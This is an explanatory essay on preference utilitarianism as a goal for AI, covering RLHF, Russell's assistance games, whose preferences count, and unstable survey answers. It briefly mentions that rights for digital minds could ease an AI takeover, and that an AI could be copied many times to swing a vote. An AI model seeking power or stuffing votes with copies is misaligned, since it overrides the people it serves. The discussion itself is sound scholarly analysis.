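# Whose preferences should an AI aggregate, and what counts as a preference?

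## What would it mean for an AI to satisfy people's preferences?

Preference utilitarianism, a theory in moral philosophy, holds that the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects, with no extra weight for anyone's preferences because of who they are. All utilitarians judge acts by their consequences, and consequences by how well people fare. Preference utilitarians add that people fare well when they get what they prefer, whether or not it makes them happy. Economists and philosophers developed the theory in the second half of the twentieth century to guide private conduct and public policy. People have since applied the theory to AI as well. AI developers need a goal for their systems, and satisfying people's preferences is an attractive candidate because it seems to spare developers from deciding what is good.

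A formula makes the idea exact. Let $u_i(a)$ be a number for how well act $a$ satisfies the preferences of person $i$. The right act is then the one with the largest total:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i u_i(a)$$

In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams (1982) split utilitarianism into three claims, all of which the formula contains. The value of a situation depends only on how well off people are in it (welfarism), the total is found by simple addition (sum-ranking), and acts are right or wrong according to the situations they lead to (consequentialism). Sen and Williams object that once a utilitarian has noted a person's utility, nothing else about that person matters, so people are counted much as petrol tanks are in statistics on national petrol use. An AI system that followed the formula would likewise weigh nothing about a person except the number that stands for them.

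### Why preferences and not happiness

The older utilitarians were hedonists, so their $u_i$ measured happiness, the balance of pleasure over pain. Singer's *Practical Ethics* sets out the classical view, on which an act is right if no alternative would produce more net happiness for all those affected.

The economist John Harsanyi thought that a theory that counts only happiness gets human motivation wrong, because happiness is just one of many things people want. People also want certain things to be true of the world, not only to feel a certain way. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he pointed out that people want love, success and respect, and would turn down an illusion of these even if it felt exactly like the real thing. Parents who make sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's happiness, not their own. Pleasure also often depends on an earlier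 desire. A fan enjoys her team's victory because she already wanted the team to win.

Harsanyi's positive argument rests on a principle he called preference autonomy. In an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, he wrote that when we decide what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". The principle counts against hedonism, and also against the philosopher G. E. Moore, who wanted to maximise mental states of intrinsic worth, such as the enjoyment of art or friendship. Harsanyi observed that people do not live only for such states, and that it is hard to see how anyone could prove that they ought to. He accepted that people sometimes want what is bad for them, but he explained this as a conflict with their own "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they were fully informed and reasoned carefully.

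Preference autonomy makes each person the judge of their own good, but it gives nobody a reason to care about anyone else's. Harsanyi conceded that rationality alone does not commit anyone to a humanitarian morality. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare went further and tried to derive impartiality from the logic of moral words.

A moral judgement, on Hare's account, has two formal features. It prescribes, which is to say that it tells people what to do. It is also universal, so it covers every situation of the same kind, whoever happens to occupy which role. Suppose that a man wants to practise the trumpet at midnight and his neighbour wants to sleep. If he judges that he ought to play, he is also prescribing trumpet practice for the case where he is the one in bed, and in that case he would have the neighbour's wish for sleep, not his own wish for music. So he cannot simply consult what he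 wants now. He has to imagine himself in each position in turn, with the desires that belong to it, and prescribe what he would want for all of them taken together. Hare argued that this comes to the same thing as giving equal weight to everyone's equal desires and satisfying them as far as possible. (He meant the desires people would have if they were prudent and well informed, a qualification close to Harsanyi's.)

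This procedure counts the man's moral ideals only as the desires of one affected party among others. Bernard Williams found that absurd. He thought nobody can be asked to set aside the projects his life is built around because the calculation goes against them. Hare replied that Christians and humanists had always asked for something similar, and that "integrity" was a flattering name for pursuing one's own projects. They disagreed about how impartial a person can be morally required to be. Williams's objection presumably wouldn't apply to a machine with no projects of its own, but it would still apply to the people whose preferences the machine adds up.

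Peter Singer, who defended preference utilitarianism for much of his career, gives a simpler argument. He argues that an ethical justification has to address a larger audience than oneself. Macbeth's wish to be king is therefore not even a weak ethical justification for killing Duncan. From this Singer argues that we must give other people's interests the same weight as our own. A student summary from Oxford University Press describes his principle as weighing all similar interests equally, whatever the race, gender or species of the being that has them.

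These arguments support different parts of the formula. Hare and Singer give reasons for adding and counting everyone equally, but a hedonist could accept Singer's principle too. Harsanyi's autonomy principle gives a reason to add up preferences rather than pleasures, and he also had a theorem in favour of adding. Anyone who wants an AI to add up preferences needs both kinds of argument.

### Four things that "preference" can mean

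Harsanyi used the term "actual preferences" for both what people choose and what they say they prefer, which often differ. An everyday example distinguishes these two kinds of preference and two others.

Anna works five kilometres from home. When a city survey asks how she would like to get to work, she ticks "bicycle". This is her stated preference, what she says she prefers when asked. On weekday mornings she drives. An observer who saw only traffic records would conclude that she prefers driving, and that is her revealed preference, the one her choices are evidence for. One Sunday she compares prices and timetables, talks to a colleague who has sold his car, and decides that the bus would suit her best. The bus is now her considered preference, one she has actually formed after weighing information and arguments. But her timetable is out of date. The bus no longer stops near her house,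 and a new railway station has opened behind the office. Her informed preference is the train, which she would prefer if she knew this and thought it through.

None of the four is a lie, but each has a weakness as evidence. Anna gave up nothing by answering the survey. She may drive more because she drops a child off at school than because she likes cars. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, lists such constraints among the reasons behavior is an unreliable guide to what people want.

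Considered and informed preferences are easy to confuse. A person actually forms a considered preference, so a researcher can ask about it, but it is only as reliable as the information behind it, such as Anna's timetable. An informed preference avoids this problem because it is hypothetical. Nobody, including Anna, has observed her informed preference for the train. Harsanyi called informed preferences theoretical constructs for this reason. He gave the example of a man with pneumonia who asks for medicine B because he mistakenly believes it works, when medicine A is the best treatment for him. The man's informed preference is for A. This case is easy because we can be confident that he wants to get well, and only the means are in doubt.

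### How preferences get into an AI system

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act reliably in line with human values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the dominant practice as "preferentist". On their account, researchers model people as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and count a system as aligned when it satisfies its user's preferences or the combined preferences of many people. They think this practice is mistaken, but one can accept their description without accepting their criticism.

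The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which has three steps. First, developers collect comparisons: people look at two answers that a model has produced to the same request and pick the one they like better. Next, the developers fit a reward model, a second program that gives every answer a score. They assume that people usually, though not always, pick the answer that deserves the higher score. For answers $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, a common form of the assumption is

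$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where $\beta$ stands for how reliably choices follow scores. At $\beta = 0$ every choice is a coin toss, and as $\beta$ grows the better answer wins nearly always. With $\beta = 1$, a lead of one point means that people pick $A$ about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting runs this backwards: the developers know the choices and look for the scores that make those choices most probable. In the last step they train the original model to produce answers that score highly. The people who made the comparisons play no part in this step, since the reward model stands in for them.

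Li mentions a variant called direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Li also calls the preferences used in alignment revealed preferences, presumably because they come from choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class direct comparisons as stated preferences, which seems the better label because a rater is answering a question about which text is better and, unlike Anna in her car, does not have to live with the choice.

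Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the usual way of building AI systems, which is to give them a fixed objective and let them find the best means, breaks down outside games and laboratories. Nobody can write down human objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine will pursue the flawed version anyway. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

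A machine that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to accept correction. For example, a household robot could sell its owner's old piano to make room. The robot estimates a 60% chance that she would be glad, worth +10 to her, and a 40% chance that she would be upset, worth −10. If it sells the piano without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and if it does nothing, the value is 0. If it announces the plan and lets her switch it off, the sale goes ahead only when she wants it, and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Deferring to her is therefore the best option, even though the robot's estimate favoured selling over doing nothing. The advantage shrinks if she is a poor judge of what she wants, and it disappears if the robot is certain of her preference. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* calls the general setting an "assistance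 game", in which a human and a robot share one payoff that only the human knows.

Behaviour in this scheme includes commands, requests, permissions and even inaction, as well as purchases and clicks (Russell, 2022, *If We Succeed*), so stated preferences count as evidence alongside revealed ones. Russell also warns against reading behaviour too literally, because a machine that watched someone lose at chess and assumed the player was perfectly rational would conclude that the player wanted to lose.

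Russell calls Harsanyi's theory "roughly consistent" with his own first principle, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) presents maximising human utilities as a robot's task under utilitarianism. Russell has also answered the charge that he would be installing his own values in machines. In a passage reprinted in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, he replies that a machine could learn a separate model of preferences for each of the billions of people on Earth. A simple utilitarian AI that added up everyone's utilities would then automatically reflect the variety of human values. This answers the charge of imposing one set of values, but it does not tell the machine what to do when preferences conflict, which Russell lists among the open problems. His proposal has influenced the industry less than the debate. "No one much listened,"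 according to Air Mail's *The View from Here*.

### The majority-approval rule

RLHF and assistance games both involve a good deal of inference about what people want. A designer could skip nearly all of it by asking the public directly and training a model to state whichever position the most people say they approve. Call this the majority-approval rule. For a population of $N$ people and a set of positions $P$, the model states

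$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in P} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i(p)$$

where $a_i(p)$ is 1 if person $i$ answers "approve" when asked about position $p$, and 0 otherwise. With more than two positions on offer, the largest share can be well under half.

The formula has the same form as the utilitarian one, except that a yes-or-no answer replaces the utility. It is easy to apply because it fixes three design choices in advance. The survey population has standing, meaning that theirs are the preferences that count. Survey answers measure those preferences. The aggregation rule, the procedure for turning many preferences into one choice, is a head count.

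Suppose a town surveys its 100 residents on whether to close the main street to cars, and 60 say yes and 40 say no. "Close it" has an approval share of 0.60 and "keep it open" has 0.40, so a model following the majority-approval rule outputs "close it".

The 60 approvals can be evidence that closing the street would satisfy people's preferences better than leaving it open, but they do not make closing it right. Singer argues that if "wrong" meant only "my society disapproves", an opinion poll could show a moral judgement to be false, and reformers would be mistaken by definition until most people agreed with them.

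The survey answers are good evidence only if several things are true. The 100 residents must be everyone the closure affects. Each must have had a view before the survey and reported it honestly. They must know what the closure would do to traffic and to the shops, and they must be answering for their own lives, not for how their neighbours ought to live. Nobody can have got their opinion from the model. Each of the 40 must stand to lose about as much as each of the 60 would gain. If all of this holds, the 60 gains outweigh the 40 losses, and the option with more support also has the higher utilitarian sum.

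## Whose preferences would be counted?

The survey about the main street went to the town's 100 residents. A closure would also affect people who live elsewhere, such as the baker who commutes in and the drivers who cut through town. Suppose there are 30 of them, all against the closure, each with as much at stake as a resident. Counting them would turn a majority of 60 to 40 for the closure into a majority of 70 to 60 against it.

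In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) identified three reasons people give for designing AIs to act on the combined views of society. The procedural reason is that fairness requires giving people a say in decisions that affect them, so AI designers should not impose their own ethics on everyone else. The abstention reason is more about convenience, since designers who would rather not deal with ethical questions can leave them to society. The wise-crowd reason is that combining many people's views gives better results than relying on one person's.

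The procedural and wise-crowd reasons conflict. The wise-crowd argument needs a standard for judging which results are better. If that standard is the crowd's own opinion, the argument is circular, because the crowd will always do well by it. So the argument works only for someone who already has an ethical view to judge the results by, and the procedural argument was meant to keep such views out of the design. Preference utilitarians have such a view, so they can use a survey as evidence, but they can't also claim to be neutral.

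Baum thinks the abstention reason fails outright, because designers still have to choose whose preferences count (standing), how to identify them (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation), all of which the majority-approval rule fixes in advance. In his example, a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its occupants gives standing only to them, and it may well drive faster than other people would like. One study he cites found that programming alone can change such a car's energy efficiency by 13% per mile. An environmentalist who drives fast poses a measurement problem, because her stated preference conflicts with her revealed one, as Anna's does. Baum doubts that working out her idealised view would settle the matter. Aggregation is difficult too, because majority preferences can be circular, with one majority preferring A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

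Designers can't leave these decisions to the machine. It could poll people about who should have standing, but somebody would first have to tell it whom to poll.

If people agreed, it would matter much less whose preferences were counted. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) suggests that people disagree. It analyzes PRISM, a dataset in which people from many backgrounds gave feedback on conversations with AI models. Nearly everyone seems to want truthful answers, but people have different ideas of what makes an answer true. They disagree openly about whether an AI should act like a person and how strict its guardrails should be.

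### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

Political theorists call this difficulty the boundary problem. The town could hold a referendum on whether commuters get a vote, but it would first have to decide whether commuters may vote in that referendum, and so on without end. Arrhenius (2018), in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives the example of the Good Friday Agreement on Northern Ireland. Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland each held a referendum on it, while Great Britain's citizens were represented only by their government. Two sincere democrats could disagree about who should have voted. An old-style unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone, while an Irish nationalist would have called those boundaries arbitrary.

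Frederick Whelan, who named the boundary problem in 1983, concluded that democratic theory cannot solve it. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, replies that this follows only if democracy is nothing more than a procedure. People have reasons for wanting democracy, above all that they regard one another as equals, and those reasons can also guide the choice of who takes part. Arrhenius similarly argues that utilitarians who see voting as a mere tool should distribute votes in whatever way produces the most welfare. An AI designer is in much the same position, since a survey can't determine who should be included in it, but the moral theory behind it might.

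The best-known proposal is to give a say to everyone the decision affects. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, traces this all-affected principle to Roman private law. Arrhenius supports it with an imaginary case in which the US government holds a referendum on where to conduct a nuclear test. Fallout from one site would kill Americans, and fallout from the other would kill only Mexicans, so Americans vote for the second. If existing borders determine who votes, nothing is democratically wrong with this result.

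The principle is itself circular, as the political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out. The decision affects the commuters if the town closes its street but not if it keeps the street open, so whether they belong in the vote depends on how the vote comes out. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which for most sizable decisions means nearly everyone in the world. That seems excessive for a town council, but less so for a chatbot that people use in most countries.

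Both Arrhenius and Tännsjö (2007), in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, favour giving people influence in proportion to what they have at stake. Tännsjö suggests measuring a person's stake as the largest difference in value, for that person, between the possible outcomes. With only two options this leads straight back to utilitarianism. Let everyone vote for the option that suits them better, and let each vote weigh as much as the voter's stake, $|u_i(\text{close}) - u_i(\text{open})|$. The weighted votes for closing minus the weighted votes against then come to

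$$\sum_i \big(u_i(\text{close}) - u_i(\text{open})\big)$$

which is positive exactly when closing the street has the larger utilitarian total. With such weights it hardly matters if the survey reaches too many people, because someone with nothing at stake has a weight of zero. A head count gives that person a full vote. The majority-approval rule therefore depends on drawing the boundary correctly far more than a utilitarian sum does.

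Weighting by stakes has consequences that many voters would dislike. Song notes that if a US trade decision affected the basic interests of many Latin Americans but only minor interests of US citizens, the Latin Americans should have more say.

Some people with a great deal at stake in a decision should also have no vote at all. In Robert Nozick's example, someone's choice of spouse may devastate a rejected suitor, but he doesn't get a say in it. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, adds the example of candidates for a university job, who are not on the hiring committee. She separates who should make a decision from how they should make it. The all-affected principle is a bad answer to the first question but a better answer to the second, since people who decide something should usually consider the interests of those it affects. She finds exceptions to this too. A hiring committee,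 for example, owes candidates fair treatment but shouldn't choose based on what would be best for them.

### Being asked and being counted

Valentini's distinction also applies to AI, because developers can either ask a person for her view or count her interests as someone else describes them. A considerate person likewise takes the suitor's feelings into account, even though he has no vote.

The utilitarian formula requires only the right number for each person, regardless of who supplies it. Under the majority-approval rule, anyone who doesn't answer the survey has no effect on the result, so a baby's interests count only if the adults think of babies when they answer.

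Users are the easiest people to ask, and they know the product. But *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) groups them with the companies that build and sell AI, as people directly involved with it, and contrasts them with the much larger public that it affects. Learning from users also tends to give the most weight to the heaviest users. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives the example of an imaginary AI assistant that learns from 5,000 reviewers at a conference. Senior reviewers write more reviews, so the assistant picks up their style, helps them more and gets more data from them. In the course's illustrative model, a 10% advantage grows to 40% after 15 rounds.

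Paid annotators, who compare answers for RLHF, are cheap to recruit and can follow detailed instructions. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) recount in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that, in the early years of the technique, developers found annotators on labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork or through contractors such as Scale AI. Developers used these small pools because they were convenient, and did not choose them to represent the public. Conitzer and colleagues would start from everyone the system will affect. Where it is impossible to ask them all, they would pick a representative sample or let those affected elect representatives, so that annotators would be answering on other people's behalf.

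The citizens of one country are a natural choice for a pollster, who already has samples of them. Song thinks that a democratic public should be the people of a state, because states secure the equal rights that democracy requires, and people within a state are more likely to have the solidarity that makes them listen to one another and pay for the worse off. This is a good argument for parliaments, but it seems weaker for a survey that trains a model, because respondents don't have to deliberate together or fund a welfare state. Counting only citizens also leaves out people across the border who have a lot at stake. For example, Sweden built its Barsebäck nuclear plant just across the water from Copenhagen. The Danes had almost no democratic influence over the site, though they would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident.

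Including all living humans avoids that problem and fits utilitarianism's impartiality. It also means counting the preferences of murderers and people who would enjoy a cruel machine. Baum sees a case for excluding them, as some democracies exclude convicted felons, but somebody would have to define the excluded class, and ideas about who is mad or dangerous have changed greatly. *Relative Principals* objects that the values all humans share, such as justice and welfare, are too abstract to guide a machine's actions.

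In practice, "all living humans" usually means adults, which leaves out the roughly one quarter of the world's population under 15. Children are usually excluded because they lack the capacity for reasoned judgement. That is a reason not to ask them what they want, but it doesn't justify ignoring their preferences. Baum thinks that excluding children may do limited damage as long as parents have standing, since parents care a great deal about how their children fare. Some bias would remain, since younger people are, for instance, more accepting of gay and transgender people than older people are.

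Future people can't answer a survey, and they may vastly outnumber people alive today. Baum fears that an AI which consults only the living would use up resources and leave future people worse off, because people typically value the future less than the present. Some theorists have proposed reserving seats in parliament for representatives of future generations, but Tännsjö objects that future people could never hold these representatives to account.

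He also argues that there is nobody in the distant future to represent. Major policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations different policies lead to different people. Someone born three centuries from now near our nuclear waste can't complain that a safer policy would have made her better off, because under that policy she would never have existed.

Suppose we count merely possible people. One policy leads to 10 billion very happy people and another to 11 billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. A head count favors the second policy. Weighting by stakes reverses this. If a very happy life is worth 90 and a life barely worth living is worth 1, the totals are 900 billion and 11 billion. But a trillion lives barely worth living would then outweigh the 10 billion happy ones. Tännsjö, a total utilitarian, can accept that result but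 expects many people won't. He recommends that we stop trying to aggregate future people's interests and instead ask living people what it would be right to do about the future, rather than what they want. This works only if people are better than chance at answering.

Animals clearly want things, and Singer's principle forbids discounting an interest because of its holder's species. Baum imagines robots that run factory farms. If they learn their values only from humans, they could continue the present treatment of livestock or make it worse, since farm managers may be more callous than farmhands. If they also learn from the animals, they might find ways to treat them better or, in the extreme case, conclude that they should release the animals. The main objection to counting animals' preferences is that they are hard to measure. Animals can't answer questionnaires, and researchers who watch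 their behaviour or scan their brains need sweeping assumptions to infer preferences from the results. Someone would have to represent them, as Conitzer and colleagues suggest for both animals and small children.

### AI systems and the problem of copies

Whether AI systems themselves should have standing depends partly on whether they have interests. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) supposes that AI systems can have interests, and describes Emma, an imaginary AI whose mind works much like an adult human's. Emma has to obey laws and company rules but can't vote, own property or even form political views. The paper argues that this wrongs her just as it would wrong a person. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes instead that nobody should build machines that would deserve such rights. Even if Emma's claim is sound, granting AIs rights could give them dangerous power.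 *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that rights for digital people could prevent great harm, but that some of those rights would make it easier for them to take over.

In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median forecast was that half of citizens will want basic protection from harm for digital minds (computer systems with experiences of their own), and that 30% will want civil rights beyond that. If this is right, more people will support counting the interests of AI systems than giving them a say.

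Unlike any other candidate, an AI can be copied. In the town example, 60 residents want to close the street and 40 oppose it. If the town gives standing to an AI system that prefers to keep the street open, its owner needs 21 copies to win by 61 to 60. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, lists this kind of mass production among the ways to manipulate a system that follows society's values. It could be as simple as copying software onto new hardware.

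The town could allow one vote per model, however many copies are running. But if each copy has preferences of its own, this treats a million beings as one. Baum compares disenfranchising AI systems for fear of their numbers to apartheid, under which a white minority denied the vote to a black majority. Giving every copy a vote, however, would let the copies control the outcome. A utilitarian sum raises the same dilemma. Copies without a vote can't swing a survey, but their preferences still count in the sum, where a million small stakes outweigh the large stakes of a few people. To prevent that, a designer would have to cap the copies' total weight, and so give up counting everyone equally.

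### Whose opinions current systems reflect

Researchers can test whose opinions a system reflects by giving it questions from a public survey and comparing its answers with people's. A common score runs from 0 to 1. To calculate it, researchers measure how far the answers would have to move along the scale for the two sets to match, divide this by the largest possible distance, subtract the result from 1, and average over all questions. For example, a model that splits 50–50 on a yes-or-no question scores 0.9 against a group that splits 60–40 and 0.6 against one that splits 90–10.

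A reward model's leanings can pass into the systems that developers train with it. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open-source reward models, most of them from 2023. Elle had each model score every possible answer to 493 questions from surveys of Americans, converted the scores to percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How closely the two matched depended more on the reward model than on the group. On the PRISM data, with a slightly different measure of distance, alignment with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930.

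Still, the reward models were largely closest to the same groups. The average correlation between their rankings of groups was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.05 for US citizenship. The models were closest to Southerners with less formal education, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

A reward model whose scores barely differ between answers produces nearly even percentages, and those will match any group whose members disagree a lot among themselves, as the 50–50 example shows. So the match doesn't show that reward models reproduce Southerners' opinions. The consistent ranking is better evidence that the errors of different reward models won't cancel out.

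In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) took 144 questions that the World Values Survey had asked more than 1,000 people in each of 66 countries and regions. They asked eight language models to give a percentage for every answer. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, had the highest average score across countries, 0.862.

The averages don't show how much scores differ between countries. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 against the United States and 0.895 against Chile, but 0.817 against China, 0.788 against Myanmar and 0.786 against Egypt. On a question with four ordered answers, these scores mean it was off by about a third of a step for Americans and nearly two thirds of a step for Egyptians. Liu and colleagues also used the average of human opinion as a stand-in for a model that favours nobody. Compared with that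 average, DeepSeek-R1 was too close to some rich countries and not close enough to most others, including Chile.

A model that writes down percentages may be estimating what people think rather than revealing the positions it would take in conversation. The study still gives evidence about whose opinions the models know best. Across the countries and models that Liu and colleagues tested, asking the questions in the local language improved the score in over 82% of cases. DeepSeek-R1's score when compared with China, for example, rose from 0.817 to 0.850 when the questions were in Chinese.

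## Does a survey answer record a preference?

Elle, like Liu and colleagues, scored AI models by how closely their output matched people's survey answers. A high score matters only if those answers record what people prefer. Some residents of the town may never have thought about closing the main street until the surveyor called. They could admit this or come up with an answer. Political scientists call an answer from someone who had no prior view on the matter a non-attitude.

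Non-attitudes can decide a survey's result. Suppose only 40 of the 100 residents had thought about the closure, and they oppose it by 24 to 16. The other 60 hear a question that mentions cleaner air, and 44 say yes. The result is again 60 to 40 for closing the street, although most residents who had a view oppose it.

### Answers that change between interviews

The evidence for non-attitudes goes back to *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), by the political scientist Philip Converse. He used a survey in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

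If people's answers changed because they had changed their minds, those changes should add up over time, so answers from 1956 should resemble those from 1960 less than those from 1958. If opinions drift at a steady rate and the correlation between answers is 0.3 over two years, it should be about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 over four. Converse found that the correlations over four years were about as high as those over two. The clearest case was a question on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The answers almost perfectly fitted a model in which some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random.

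If a share $s$ of people have fixed opinions in this model, the share who take the same side twice is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

For 13 in 20, $s$ is 0.3, so 70% of people would be guessing. This is a rough estimate because most issues fitted the model less well than power and housing did.

Christopher Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed the questions instead. Suppose everyone has a stable opinion, but the questions are so vague that each answer contains a lot of random error. If $\rho$ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from people's true opinions, then

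$$r_{\text{observed}} = \rho \times r_{\text{true}}$$

With $\rho = 0.3$ and opinions that never change ($r_{\text{true}} = 1$), the observed correlation is 0.3 over both two years and four. So Converse's pattern is what one would see if people had firm opinions and the survey measured them badly. To tell the two explanations apart, Achen checked whether the errors were larger among people with little education or interest in politics, as they should be if ignorance caused them. He found little difference.

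Later work partly supports him. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same broad subject so that random errors cancelled out. The averages were much more stable than answers to single questions. This shows that many people have lasting general leanings, for example towards more or less government spending, but not that they have a view on each particular question. The majority-approval rule works one question at a time, so it relies on the less stable kind of answer.

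### Opinions on a law that does not exist

Achen's explanation can't apply to a question about something nobody could have an opinion on. Around 1980, George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked Americans whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the researchers had made up, should be repealed. About a third of respondents gave an opinion anyway, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* notice on his work. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions".

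The share of people who give an opinion on a fictitious or little-known law depends heavily on how easy it is to decline. Bishop's group got opinions from 20% to 40% of people across several surveys about such laws, according to HuffPost's *Beware*. Respondents could say that they didn't know, but interviewers did not suggest it. When the researchers added the option "haven't thought much about this issue" in one experiment, the share with an opinion on one such law fell from 24% to 4%.

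Bishop's group suspected that people felt pressure to answer and based their answers on the wording of the question. Howe and Krosnick's *The Psychology of Public Opinion* describes an experiment that supports the suspicion about pressure. Krosnick and colleagues asked people about a proposed environmental clean-up. Some had to answer aloud, while others wrote their answer down and put it in a sealed box. More people said they had no opinion when they could do so privately, and the difference was largest among those with the least formal education.

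Offering "no opinion" every time helps keep a survey from recording opinions that people don't have, but it also gives more weight to the educated. The people who choose that option tend to be those with the least schooling and those who find the issue less important, and some of them may have a view that they would have given if pressed. A designer who wants everyone to have standing has reason to worry about both including the option and leaving it out.

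In 2013 HuffPost and the polling company YouGov repeated Bishop's question online and offered "unsure" as an answer. Of 334 people who read that "some people say" the Act should be repealed, 9% agreed, 6% disagreed and 85% were unsure. The respondents came from a panel that anyone could join, so some of the 15% who gave an opinion may have picked an answer without thinking about the question. But Bishop's original surveys, which used national samples and interviewers, found a higher percentage of people giving an opinion.

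The majority-approval rule leaves out the 85% and compares only the 9% with the 6%, so a model that followed it would state that the Public Affairs Act should be repealed.

HuffPost also showed two larger groups a version that named a politician or party. When told that President Obama wanted to repeal the Act, 39% of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3% of Democrats. When told that Republicans in Congress wanted to repeal it, 28% of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4% of Republicans.

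YouGov found a weaker version of the same pattern in Britain (Jones, *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*). With no party named, 18% of people gave an opinion, 9% on each side, and men were twice as likely as women to give one. Labour voters were almost evenly split, with 12% for repeal and 11% against. When told that some Conservative politicians wanted repeal, 10% of Labour voters were for it and 24% against. When told that the politicians were Labour, 19% were for it and 4% against. These subgroups were small, so their percentages are imprecise.

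The answers that followed a party cue had a reasonable basis. A Republican who has never heard of the Public Affairs Act might reasonably guess that it is worth keeping if Obama wants to repeal it. Her answer is good evidence about whom she trusts, but a pollster would be wrong to record it as a preference for keeping the act, and an AI that learned from the poll would make the same mistake.

### How people put an answer together

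Most surveys ask about real issues, on which people have at least some relevant ideas. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman tried to explain why answers about these issues are unstable too. They dropped the assumption that people already have an opinion on each question a pollster might ask.

On their account, a person has a pool of considerations, which are reasons or feelings that could count for or against something. On most issues, most people have considerations on both sides. A resident of the town may like the thought of cleaner air and also worry about the shops. When the surveyor calls, only a few of the resident's considerations about the street come to mind, partly by chance and partly because the question or something recent brought them up. She averages these and reports the result. If the surveyor calls again in a month, other considerations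 may come to mind.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a share $q$ of her considerations favour closing the street, exactly three come to mind at random, and she says yes if at least two of them are favourable. Then

$$P(\text{yes}) = q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)$$

With $q = 0.6$, she says yes about 65% of the time and gives the same answer in two separate interviews only 54% of the time. A neighbour with $q = 0.9$ says yes 97% of the time and gives the same answer in both interviews 95% of the time. So the model predicts stable answers from people whose considerations nearly all point the same way, and nearly random answers, like those Converse described, from everyone else.

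Wording can change the answer by bringing a consideration to mind. If the question mentions cleaner air, one of the three considerations is certain to be favourable, and the probability of a yes rises from 65% to 84%. If it mentions lost trade instead, the probability falls to 36%. A town of such residents would approve the closure by 84 to 16 or reject it by 64 to 36, depending on the wording.

Real wording effects can be nearly as large. Donald Rugg reported in 1941 that 62% of Americans said the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. Question order also matters. In a 1948 survey described by Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley, 36% of Americans would let Communist reporters into the country when that question came first, but 73% would when they had just been asked whether a Communist country should let in American reporters.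 The earlier question presumably made them think about fairness.

Zaller and Feldman also had more direct evidence from a 1987 survey, in which interviewers asked people to say what came to mind as they answered questions on subjects such as government services. Many raised points on both sides. The balance of a person's remarks predicted their answer, and people whose remarks conflicted were more likely to answer differently in a later interview. These results support their theory, although people may also make up reasons to fit an answer they have already chosen.

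The theory, which draws on both Converse and Achen, is that people have considerations that bear on the question but have not yet formed an opinion on it.

### Is there a preference to discover?

Russell's machine starts out uncertain about what people prefer and learns from what they do. This assumes they already have preferences. If Zaller and Feldman are right, a resident who sees reasons on both sides may have no preference about the closure until somebody asks, and a differently worded question would have given her a different one. More data wouldn't solve the problem, because the machine could learn that she says yes 84% of the time to one wording and 36% to another, and still be unable to determine which set of answers to act on.

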